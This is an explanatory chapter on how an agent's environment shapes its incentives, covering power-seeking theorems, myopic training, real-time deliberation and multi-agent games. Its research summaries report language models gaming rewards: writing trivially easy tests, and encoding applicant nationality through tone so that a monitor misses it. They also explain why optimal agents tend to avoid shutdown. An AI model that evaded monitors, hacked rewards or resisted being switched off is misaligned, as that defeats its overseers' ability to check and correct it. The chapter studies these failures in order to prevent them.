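When actions have lasting effects, some states are useful for many different purposes. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions $R$, of what an optimal agent could achieve from there:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, E_R\big[ V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s) \big].$$

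$V^*_R$ is the value of the state under $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in the state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. If it goes left, it is switched off for good. If it goes right, it enters a hallway, where it can stay or move on to either of two rooms and stay there. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

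There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four places (off, hallway and two rooms), with no reward at the junction. The better direction depends on which place gets which reward and on the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Right is better | Left is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the next state counts) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 6 | 0 |

A patient agent avoids the off state unless that state has the highest reward of all, while a short-sighted agent has no general tendency to avoid it. The patient agent's tendency comes from the layout of the environment, so no one has to give the agent a preference for survival.

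Turner and colleagues prove two results of this kind for finite, fully observable MDPs. The first holds for every discount factor but requires a strict form of symmetry. The options after one action must include a copy of the options after the other, obtained by swapping pairs of states, and the agent must have no other way to reach the states concerned. In the example, swapping "off" with "hallway" turns being off for ever into staying in the hallway for ever, so the options on the right include a copy of those on the left. Therefore, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour right as favour left.

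The second result covers agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. It compares only the states or cycles where an agent can end up, so the routes to them need not match. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, and most environments have many other states or cycles where it can end up, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown for most rearrangements. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings.

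"Most" here means most rearrangements, each counted equally, but designers don't pick reward functions at random. If a designer gives the off state the highest reward, the optimal policy leads there. Turner and colleagues accept this, though they add that it may be hard to write a reward function whose optimal policy doesn't seek power in some harmful way.

They are more worried that trained systems rarely follow optimal policies, which they expect to "seriously constrain the applicability of this theory". Training uses reward to adjust a network's parameters, and the resulting network may not be optimizing for reward at all. They also write that their results don't prove that a superintelligent system would seek power, and they have no theorem on when gaining power takes it away from others.

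This objection makes the theorem less reliable for predicting what any particular system will do, but the incentive is still in the task. A training method that gets better at finding high-reward policies is more likely to find those that exploit this incentive. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this effect is.

### Limiting how far ahead training looks

One response is to train an agent on a sequential task as if each step were a one-shot choice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this as a defence against multi-step reward hacking. They use that term for a strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want.

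Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early step for what it makes possible later. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) credits each action only with its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens next. An agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can recognize why each step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

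They compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps.

In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower reward but wrote better code, although both methods used the same scores.

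In the second environment, the model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor but signalled nationality through the tone of its rewrite. For example, it made a Welsh teacher's finances sound healthy and an English teacher's identical finances sound doubtful. When the experimenters changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

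The third environment was a grid where the agent had to push one box into a hole. The run ended when a camera detected a box going in. By first pushing a box into the camera's line of sight, the agent could get both boxes into the hole and earn a second point. Each step subtracted 0.01 points, so without discounting, the second point could offset up to 100 extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues varied the look-ahead, which is the number of future steps whose rewards counted in training. As the look-ahead grew, the agent went from failing the task to doing it properly, and then to blocking the camera. With accurate approval, a look-ahead of one step was enough for the proper solution. Noisy approval made a longer look-ahead necessary, but even with a lot of noise, some settings gave good performance without camera blocking.

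A MONA agent will almost by definition get less of the measured reward than an ordinary agent, which is a real loss when the measured reward is accurate. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve the move, so MONA would probably not have found it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough for ordinary monitoring.

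MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that checked for the expected tests and returned their answers. Designers therefore need steps small enough for an overseer to judge. The approval score also must not depend on real outcomes. When the experimenters based the score on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, the agent learned to signal nationality to that copy, and the hack returned.

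These experiments support the claim that a shorter look-ahead removes some hacks the overseer can't detect. They are weaker evidence about long tasks, since the language models took only two steps and the longer task was a small grid.

### When separate steps are not separate

Setting the discount factor to zero doesn't ensure that an agent will ignore the future. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built problems in which a learner was meant to treat every time step as a separate episode, even though each action affected the next step.

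In one of them, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Its reward depends on both actions.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5, the same threshold as in the income example. With $\gamma = 0$ the learner should defect every time, and a learner that cooperates is exploiting its actions' effect on later rewards, which its designer meant it to ignore.

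A simple learning algorithm defected, as intended. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate received more reward over time, so the selection process copied them. Cooperation was more common with large populations and short intervals between selections. Each learner's reward function and discount factor stayed the same.

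Another common algorithm, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, failed even without selection. In three of five runs with $\gamma = 0$, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that mostly repeats its previous action mostly gets the rewards for cooperating after cooperation, which is 0, and for defecting after defection, which is −1/2. It can then credit the current action with a reward that came partly from the previous one.

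Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicted which type of article each user would click on. Showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. The service could improve its accuracy by predicting better or by ending up with users who were easier to predict. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also made the user base change faster and users' interests change more. When learners with the same accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy.

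One remedy is to rotate the learners through copies of the environment, so that each inherits the consequences of another's actions. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to nearly the intended level in most settings, but it didn't work in the news simulation.

The same weakness could affect MONA. Farquhar and colleagues prove their result for the objective that a training run optimizes, but developers also choose between runs. If they train twenty agents with MONA and release the one with the best final results, they select for long-run effects that the training objective left out. This could happen with a customer-service agent even if every conversation starts from a reset, because customers come back and developers may keep the version with the best monthly figures.

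### Reversibility and side effects

The textbook's properties don't include whether an agent can undo its actions. A crossword and untimed chess both count as sequential, but a crossword solver can erase a wrong letter, while a chess player can't move a pawn back.

Turner and colleagues show that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in a single step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$. For a patient agent, with $\gamma$ close to 1, a reversible step therefore barely affects what it can achieve later, whereas an irreversible one can remove many options. They suggest that an optimal robot crossing a room would usually avoid breaking a vase for this reason. This is only a tendency across reward functions, however, and a robot rewarded solely for reaching the far side has no reason to keep the vase intact.

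A designer can instead add a penalty for side effects. One measure, relative reachability, compares the states the agent can still reach with those it could have reached if it had done nothing. In its simplest form it is

$$d = \frac{\text{number of states the agent can no longer reach because of its actions}}{\text{total number of states}}.$$

Consider a room of six squares with a vase in the middle of the top row.

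| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Vase | Goal |
| Floor | Floor | Floor |

The agent moves one square at a time, but not diagonally, and breaks the vase if it steps on it. It can be on any of five squares while the vase is intact and any of six once the vase is broken, so there are 11 states, all reachable from the start. The direct route takes two moves and breaks the vase, while the route around the vase takes four. If the agent loses 1 point per move and nothing else affects its score, it takes the direct route and breaks the vase.

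Once the vase is broken, the agent can't return to the five states in which the vase was intact, so $d = 5/11$. Suppose the designer subtracts $w \times d$ points at the end. The way round takes two extra moves, so the agent chooses it if $w \times 5/11 > 2$, that is, if $w$ is above 4.4. If the object were a stool that the agent could push aside and put back, $d$ would be 0 and the agent could take the direct route without penalty. The designer doesn't have to specify vases in the measure, which is useful because no designer can list everything an agent shouldn't break.

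But the measure does not account for what things are worth. The result would still be 5/11 if the vase were a paper cup. A high enough $w$ would also stop the agent from doing a task that is itself irreversible, such as cracking an egg.

Comparing the agent's state with the result of doing nothing also affects its incentives. Suppose a cat is about to knock the vase over. If the designer compared the agent's state with the starting state instead, the agent would lose points if the cat broke the vase, so it would have a reason to interfere with the cat. Under the comparison with doing nothing, the agent loses no points because the vase would have broken anyway, so it has no reason to save the vase.

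Relative reachability can also add to the problem that Turner and colleagues describe. Adding an "off" state to the room, which the agent can enter from anywhere but never leave, brings the total to 12 states. Breaking the vase then gives $d = 5/12$, while being switched off gives $d = 11/12$ because the agent can no longer reach any of the other 11 states. If the agent's own behaviour prompts the operator to press the switch, the penalty for shutdown is more than twice the penalty for breaking the vase. The designer can remove the shutdown penalty by assuming in the comparison that the operator would have pressed the switch anyway. But the agent then also receives no penalty for avoiding the switch, as long as it could still be switched off later.

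## What changes when the world moves while the agent is thinking?

Most of the agents discussed so far could think for as long as they liked because nothing happened until they acted. In a dynamic environment, the situation may change before the agent has finished thinking, so delay can do harm even if computing power is free. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that the usual theory of rational choice suits an agent with unlimited resources, which could work out its best action at every instant. A real agent needs time to do this, and the longer it takes, the more likely the facts it started from are to have changed.

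### The cost of deliberation

Suppose that acting at once succeeds 60% of the time. A considered plan succeeds 90% of the time if the world has not changed and fails if it has, and each second of thought carries a 10% chance of a change. After $t$ seconds of thought, the plan succeeds with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.9^t,$$

which is 66% for three seconds and 53% for five. Three seconds of thought is worth it and five is not. The break-even point is a little under four seconds.

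The result depends heavily on what happens when a plan is outdated. If an outdated plan still works 30% of the time, the agent succeeds 65% of the time after five seconds of thought, which is again better than acting at once. The agent could also check the world once more before acting, and fall back on its quick response if something has changed. It then succeeds 78% of the time after five seconds of thought. With this check, thinking never does worse than acting at once, provided that the check takes no time and the opportunity is still there.

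Plans tend to improve gradually as the agent thinks. Suppose a plan starts with a 60% chance of working if the world stays the same, and each second of thought halves the gap between that chance and 90%. Suppose also that the world has a 10% chance of changing each second, and that outdated plans always fail. The overall chance of success is then 67.5% after one second, 66.8% after two and 62.9% after three. If the agent can stop only at whole seconds, it should stop after one, when the plan is still far from its best. In general, the agent should keep thinking as long as the expected improvement outweighs the expected loss from the delay, but to apply this rule it needs an estimate of how fast the world changes.

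### Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world for studying this trade-off. A robot moves around a grid, takes tiles to holes and avoids obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best strategy for deciding when to reason depends largely on the environment, a narrower version of the textbook's claim about agent design.

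Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simplified Tileworld. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long the agent took to make a plan, and how much of a plan it carried out before reconsidering. A "bold" agent finished its plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered at every opportunity. They measured effectiveness as the share of available points the agent collected.

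In slowly changing worlds, bold agents did better because cautious ones spent time replanning and ended up with much the same plans. Every agent scored lower as the world sped up, and the bold ones lost their lead because they kept walking towards holes that had vanished and ignored nearer ones that had appeared. Cautious agents overtook them in fast worlds if planning took little time, but when planning took longer, bold agents stayed ahead over a wider range of speeds. A bold agent also did better if it dropped its plan when its target disappeared or a nearer hole opened up.

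Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the test in a richer Tileworld. The agent also had to keep itself fueled and build stockpiles of tiles, and it earned more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running each combination 51 times. Each run lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one square.

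The most committed agent had the higher average at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest or fastest world. In the slowest world, there was usually time for everything, and scores varied a great deal by luck. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly every task. Commitment helped most at the rates in between. Pollack explained this by two effects that grow with the rate of change. Extra reasoning does more harm because there is less time to respond, but each missed opportunity also matters more because the agent can complete fewer tasks.

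So Pollack confirmed that commitment is useful but did not find the reversal that Kinny and Georgeff had found in fast worlds. This may be because her committed agents could still react to major changes. They screened out options that conflicted with their current plans, unless an option looked important enough to trigger an override.

Tileworld was an early test of whether a property of the environment predicts the right design, and the answer was a qualified yes. Which design did better depended on how fast the world changed compared with the time needed to plan. The textbook's table records neither quantity and lists all of these worlds as "dynamic".

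A robot experiment used much the same idea as the bold agent that reacts to important events. Robot-control models often produce a batch of movements at a time, so the robot may carry on with an old batch after the scene has changed. Constant replanning doesn't solve this, because joining many short batches makes the motion unreliable. In *React When You Need To*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm batches of 50 movements, at 30 a second. Up to 15 times a second, a small program compared the camera's view with the view at the time of the last plan. It triggered a new plan early only if the scene had changed enough in two consecutive checks.

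In one task, the arm had to carry a cube past a person's hand, which kept moving into the arm's path in some trials. In another, it had to put an object on a plate that a person kept pulling away. The method succeeded in 95% of trials on average, 55 percentage points more than the best competing method. A person reacting to the robot caused these changes, but the scheduling rule only had to detect that something had moved.

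### Reinforcement learning without a pause button

An ordinary MDP has no clock. The state stays as it is until the agent picks an action, however long that takes. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, add a default behaviour, which is whatever happens when the agent has no action ready. A robot might stay still, for example, or repeat its last movement. They then split the agent's regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible policy, into three parts:

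$$\Delta_{\text{realtime}} = \Delta_{\text{learn}} + \Delta_{\text{inaction}} + \Delta_{\text{delay}}.$$

The learning term is the loss from exploring and making mistakes, which occurs even if the world pauses while the agent thinks. The inaction term is the loss from steps on which the default behaviour runs instead of the agent's choice. If the world advances every 0.1 seconds and the agent needs a full second per action, the default runs on nine steps out of ten. In the worst case, where the default is always a poor choice, this loss persists however much the agent learns.

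More hardware can remove the inaction term. Ten copies of the agent, started 0.1 seconds apart, together deliver an action at every step. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gets a similar effect inside a single network by having its layers process successive observations in parallel. Neither method makes individual decisions faster, so every action is still based on an observation that is a second old.

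The delay term measures the loss from that. In Riemer and colleagues' worst-case bound, it grows with $1 - p^k$, where $k$ is the number of steps that pass during one decision and $p$ is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. With ten steps, this quantity is about 0.10 if $p = 0.99$ and about 0.65 if $p = 0.9$. It is zero in a deterministic world, because the agent can in principle work out what state the world will be in when its action takes effect. To do so, it must account for the actions it has already committed to, and *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) makes the same point about robots.

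The effect of a world's speed therefore depends on how predictable the world is. Given enough hardware, a slow agent can cope with a world that moves quickly but predictably, but it may fail in a slower world full of surprises. Riemer and colleagues tested their approach on real-time simulations of Game Boy games, including Pokémon and Tetris, and could use models several orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods allowed. The number of copies of the model has to grow in proportion to the time each decision takes, so using this approach with a large language model requires a lot of hardware.

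Ignoring even a short delay can make an agent fail many more tasks. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared ways of handling delay in simulated control tasks. With a delay of eight steps, a naive method solved fewer than 40% of tasks, while the best method solved more than 90%.

### Language-model agents against the clock

Most tests of language-model agents pause the environment while the model thinks, but in Meta's Gaia2 benchmark, the time a model takes to respond advances the simulation's clock. *ARE* (2025) introduced the benchmark, and *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The benchmark's 1,120 scenarios take place in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps. In one timed task, the agent has to message the colleagues its user is meeting today to ask who will order the cab, and order one itself if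 nobody has answered after three minutes. A separate program checks each action that changes something, including its timing.

The results for GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, show the trade-off. "Execution" tasks require a long series of correct actions, and "Time" tasks must be done on schedule.

| Reasoning effort | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
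| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

At high effort, GPT-5 had the best overall score of the models tested, 42.1%, but completed none of the Time tasks. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time models spent generating text, GPT-5's Time score rose to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slow reasoning therefore accounts for much of the failure but not all of it, since GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of the Time tasks. Some of these tasks also required several actions at nearly the same moment, which the test software could not fully support because it allowed only one action at a time.

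These models are now old, but newer ones have the same difficulty. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 180 tasks in six kinds of video game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a model built for quick choices, took about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51, on a scale where 100 means reaching a target set for each game. Speed alone was not enough, since several of the fastest models did much worse than Jev and no model averaged more than 16.62.

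Even a small delay can make a safe move fatal. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the board. The model took 824 milliseconds to answer, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so the snake turned one square too late and ran into a deadly decoy.

One way to combine slow thought with fast action is to run two models side by side. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) had one model keep planning while the other chose each move from the latest observation and whatever the planner had written so far. They measured time in generated tokens (word fragments) so that the results would not depend on the hardware. As the time available per step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the average score of a planner working alone dropped from 0.92 to 0.05, while the combined design's dropped from 0.90 to 0.58. A purely reactive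 agent coped with the time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder.

Pan and colleagues instead moved the slow thinking to the time between games. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused games and wrote short instructions, which Jev then followed on its own. Two rounds of this raised Jev's average to 24.19.

The remaining option is to train a single model under a running clock. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small language model playing Snake and Frogger (a game about crossing a busy road). The table shows the model's average reward on the kinds of Snake task it had trained on, for different limits on how many tokens it could generate before the game moved on. Each row adds one change to the row above.

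| Training | 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game keeps running | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New observations arrive in mid-thought | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Time pressure rises gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Letting the model see new observations while it reasons serves the same purpose as the last look in the earlier example, and it helped most when the model had time to use them. The version trained on a game that paused while it reasoned had learned how to play, but not when to stop thinking. Two simple games and one small model are weak evidence about messier tasks. Still, the choice between a static and a dynamic training environment clearly mattered, even though the rules of the game were the same.

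These experiments suggest that an agent in a fast-changing environment needs some way to act before it finishes reasoning. The results don't favor one design, because using two models, adding written instructions and changing the training method all helped.

### When stopping is not safe

In the off-switch games described earlier, switching the robot off always scored 0. That is reasonable for a program in a sealed container, where nothing happens after it stops. In a dynamic world, the result of switching an agent off depends on the default behaviour that takes over. In Pan and colleagues' games, the last command stays in effect while the model thinks, so Mario keeps running towards an enemy until a new command arrives. A car that kept its last steering angle and speed would be dangerous within seconds, and one that stopped in the fast lane of a motorway might not be much safer.

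Designers of automated vehicles therefore specify the fallback in advance. SAE International, an engineering body, calls it a "minimal risk condition" in its standard vocabulary, meaning a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip, for instance because it has left the conditions it was built for. To reach that state, the vehicle may have to change lanes and find a place to pull over. Some part of the system has to keep sensing, steering and braking after the decision to stop, so a switch that cut all power at once would prevent the vehicle from stopping safely.

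A cautious fallback can also be wasteful. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) simulated a laboratory in which a language model decides whether to accept or reject a sample, and the system rejects the sample if no answer arrives in time. This fallback avoids accepting bad samples but throws away good ones. Real laboratories have such deadlines. For example, one reaction has to stop after 35 seconds.

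Multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer overstates the value of the model's reasoning when the late answers are the more valuable ones. Suppose an answer is worth 0.2 more than the fallback on average and half arrive on time, which gives an estimate of 0.1. If the late answers are worth 0.35 and the punctual ones 0.05, the laboratory gains only 0.025. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, Claude Haiku 5.5's late answers were worth about five times as much as its punctual ones, because it thought longest about the cases where thinking helped most. The estimate was about twice the true gain. Barazandeh and colleagues did not detect a deadline effect for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already made good decisions without much thought.

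They also found that the deadline became harder to meet on a busy computer. With a different model and a 45-second limit, raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56 cut the share of reasoned answers that arrived in time from 79.2% to 1.4%. The textbook calls an environment dynamic "for that agent", and here the environment became far more demanding for one agent because other users were sharing its hardware. Under heavy load, most decisions could come from a fallback that rarely ran in testing.

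### The speed of human review

Human approval also takes time. The result that a robot loses nothing by waiting for a rational, well-informed human assumes that the situation doesn't change in the meantime. Suppose an action gains 1 point 90% of the time and loses 5 points otherwise, so acting without approval gains 0.4 points on average. A perfect reviewer would block every bad case, but each second of review carries a 10% chance that the opportunity disappears, leaving a score of 0. A review lasting $t$ seconds therefore yields $0.9 \times 0.9^t$ points on average, which is better than acting alone only if the review takes less than about 7.7 seconds.

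If a bad outcome loses 50 points instead of 5, acting without approval is worth −4.1 points, and the agent should wait however long the reviewer takes, even if it misses the opportunity. The decision is hard when delay also does serious harm, as when a car has to brake.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how little time there can be to react. Prices in US financial markets collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the joint report of the US securities and futures regulators, an investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one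 14-second period, those traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while buying only about 200 more than they sold, which was too fast for a person to review each trade.

An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices steadied and began to recover. In individual shares, however, many trading firms' systems had automatically paused when prices moved sharply. With few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded at a penny and others at as much as $100,000. Both kinds of pause worked as designed, but the exchange's stopped the market for everyone, while each firm's only removed that firm from a market that kept moving.

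Whether a person can approve each action depends on how soon a late answer becomes useless:

| Task | Time available | Where human review fits |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing code in a container | No limit from the environment | Before anyone adopts the change |
| Ordering a cab if nobody replies | Minutes | Before the order, if the user is reachable |
| Stopping a chemical reaction | About 35 seconds | During the run, if someone is already watching |
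| Driving or high-frequency trading | Seconds or less | In advance, through limits and fallbacks, and afterwards |

If an action is easy to undo, the agent can act at once and let a person check later. A customer-service agent could reserve a replacement item immediately but wait for approval before paying a refund. When an action is urgent and irreversible, people have to do most of their reviewing before the agent starts, by deciding what it may do and what should happen if it runs out of time.

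## What changes when other agents are present?

In the flash crash, trading programs caused much of what changed while each of them was deciding. They count as agents by the textbook's test, because each program's earnings depended on what the others did. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig add that designing an agent for a multi-agent environment is often quite different from designing one for a single-agent environment. For instance, communication can become rational, and in some competitive environments so can acting at random.

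### The predictable penalty taker

The game of matching pennies is a simple illustration of rational randomness. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, Barfuss and Mann (2021) compare it to a penalty kick. The kicker and the keeper each choose left or right at the same time. The keeper scores if the choices match, and the kicker scores if they differ.

Suppose the kicker goes left with probability $p$ and the keeper has learned this. The keeper dives towards the likelier side, so the kicker scores with probability

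$$\min(p,\ 1-p).$$

That is 0% for a kicker who always picks the same side, 30% for one who goes left 70% of the time, and 50% for one who tosses a fair coin. Using both sides equally often is not enough, because a kicker who strictly alternates will lose every round to a keeper who has noticed the pattern.

A coin toss also helped the agent that could not tell two states apart, but nothing in that environment was learning to predict the agent. Here the coin toss guarantees the kicker 50% against any keeper, however clever, but the kicker also scores only 50% against a bad one. If a keeper dives left 70% of the time out of habit, a kicker who always goes right scores 70%. But that kicker is predictable, and a keeper who adapts can save every shot. Whether to take the guarantee or exploit the habit depends on whether the opponent is learning, which the label "multi-agent" doesn't specify.

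A best response is a policy that scores as high as possible against the policies the other agents are using. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others', so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The only equilibrium in matching pennies is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. The odds are equal because the game is symmetric. If 40% of the kicker's shots to the left go in even when the keeper guesses correctly, the kicker should go left 62.5% of the time, and will then score on 62.5% of shots whatever the keeper does.

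### Learning against a learner

An agent in a stochastic environment can learn the odds because they stay the same. When other agents are present, the odds that one agent faces include the others' policies:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\; \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s).$$

Here $a_i$ is this agent's action, $a_{-i}$ is everyone else's actions, and $\pi_{-i}$ gives the probabilities of those actions. If the others keep their policies fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP. If they learn, $\pi_{-i}$ changes, and the agent's estimates go out of date even though the rules of the game are the same. A kicker who finds that shooting right works well will do it more often. The keeper then learns to dive right, and left becomes the better choice.

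Learners may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Barfuss and Mann tested simple learners, which treat whatever they observe as the true state, in a version of the penalty game where the players sometimes swap roles. When both learners could see who was kicking, their policies cycled or moved chaotically. Their rewards quickly settled at zero, the equilibrium payoff, when neither could tell the two roles apart.

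### Shared goals, opposed goals and everything between

When agents share a performance measure, the difficulty is choosing compatible actions. Two cars that meet on a narrow road can pass if both keep left or both keep right. If each driver tosses a coin, they block each other half the time, so randomizing causes failure here, even though it helps a penalty kicker stay unpredictable to the goalkeeper. A convention solves the problem, and so does a single message, since neither driver has a reason to lie.

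In a purely competitive game, a message from an opponent is no use to the player who receives it. If the kicker in a penalty kick announces "left", the keeper should ignore it, because the kicker would only say something that helped the kicker. An agent in such a game should randomize its actions rather than rely on communication, and perhaps model the opponent if the opponent has exploitable habits.

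Most real cases are mixed, so an agent has to estimate what the others want and how they will respond. Two standard games show why. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a less valuable hare alone. The payoffs below, invented for illustration, differ between the two games in a single entry.

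| One agent's payoff when | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| it defects and the other cooperates | 7 | 1 |
| it cooperates and the other defects | −2 | −2 |
| both defect | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both agents to defect, although both would prefer that they both cooperate. A promise to cooperate doesn't help, because the agent that makes it gains by breaking it. The stag hunt has two equilibria in which neither agent acts randomly, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. An agent in the stag hunt does better by cooperating if the other is more than one-third likely to cooperate, so a believable message can be enough to get both to cooperate.

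The prisoner's dilemma changes when actions have lasting effects. Suppose the same two agents play it repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. With discount factor $\gamma$, cooperating is worth $5/(1-\gamma)$, while defecting now earns 7 and nothing afterwards, so cooperation is an equilibrium if $\gamma$ is at least 2/7. The best policy towards another agent may therefore depend on whether the task is sequential, so an agent's rows in the textbook's table can't be read separately.

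### When the customer has tools too

The customer-service agent from the earlier classification could look up orders and issue refunds, while its customer only talked. In technical support, the customer often has to act as well, by restarting a phone or changing a setting. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this situation. A language model plays the customer of a phone company and has 30 tools for inspecting and changing a simulated phone. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records. Both can change the outcome, and each can see only part of the environment.

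The formal model is a decentralised POMDP, in which several agents have separate observations and share one reward. It is far harder to solve exactly than a single-agent POMDP.

Barres and colleagues ran 114 tasks, each composed of smaller faults such as a phone left in airplane mode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 49% of attempts, o4-mini in 42% and GPT-4.1 in 34%. They then gave the agent a written summary of the problem and control of all the tools, including the customer's. Compared with this solo condition, having to work through the customer lowered success by 18% for GPT-4.1 and by 25% for o4-mini. (These are apparently percentage points.)

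The drop has more than one possible cause. The solo agent also received the criteria for success and could read the phone's settings directly, so it had better information as well as more control. Scores fell in both conditions as the number of required actions rose, and with a customer they were close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven.

In a third condition, the agent received the full list of correct actions and only had to get them carried out. Both models improved, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. Agents also tended to do better when the simulated customer was a patient 41-year-old office administrator than when it was a 64-year-old retired librarian who was confused by technical terms. When the customer had no described character, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

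The simulated customer made mistakes in 16% of the conversations that Barres and colleagues checked, and in 6% the mistake made the task impossible. The models date from early 2025, so the scores don't show how well current agents perform. The comparison is still useful because the phone, the faults and the tools are the same in both conditions, and the main change is who has the tools.

### Does everyone gain from seeing more?

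Better information can't hurt a perfectly rational agent that acts alone, since the agent can ignore it, but it can hurt when there are two agents. Barfuss and Mann had two learners play either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, with equal probability, and varied how reliably each learner could tell which game it was playing.

With the payoffs in the table above, if both agents can tell the games apart, they defect in the prisoner's dilemma and, with luck, cooperate in the stag hunt, for an average of 2.5 each. If neither can tell, they in effect play the average of the two games. Defecting against a cooperator then yields $(7+1)/2 = 4$, less than the 5 for cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. If only agent A can tell, A defects in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates in the stag hunt, while B does best by always cooperating.

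| Who can tell the games apart | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Only A | 6 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 |

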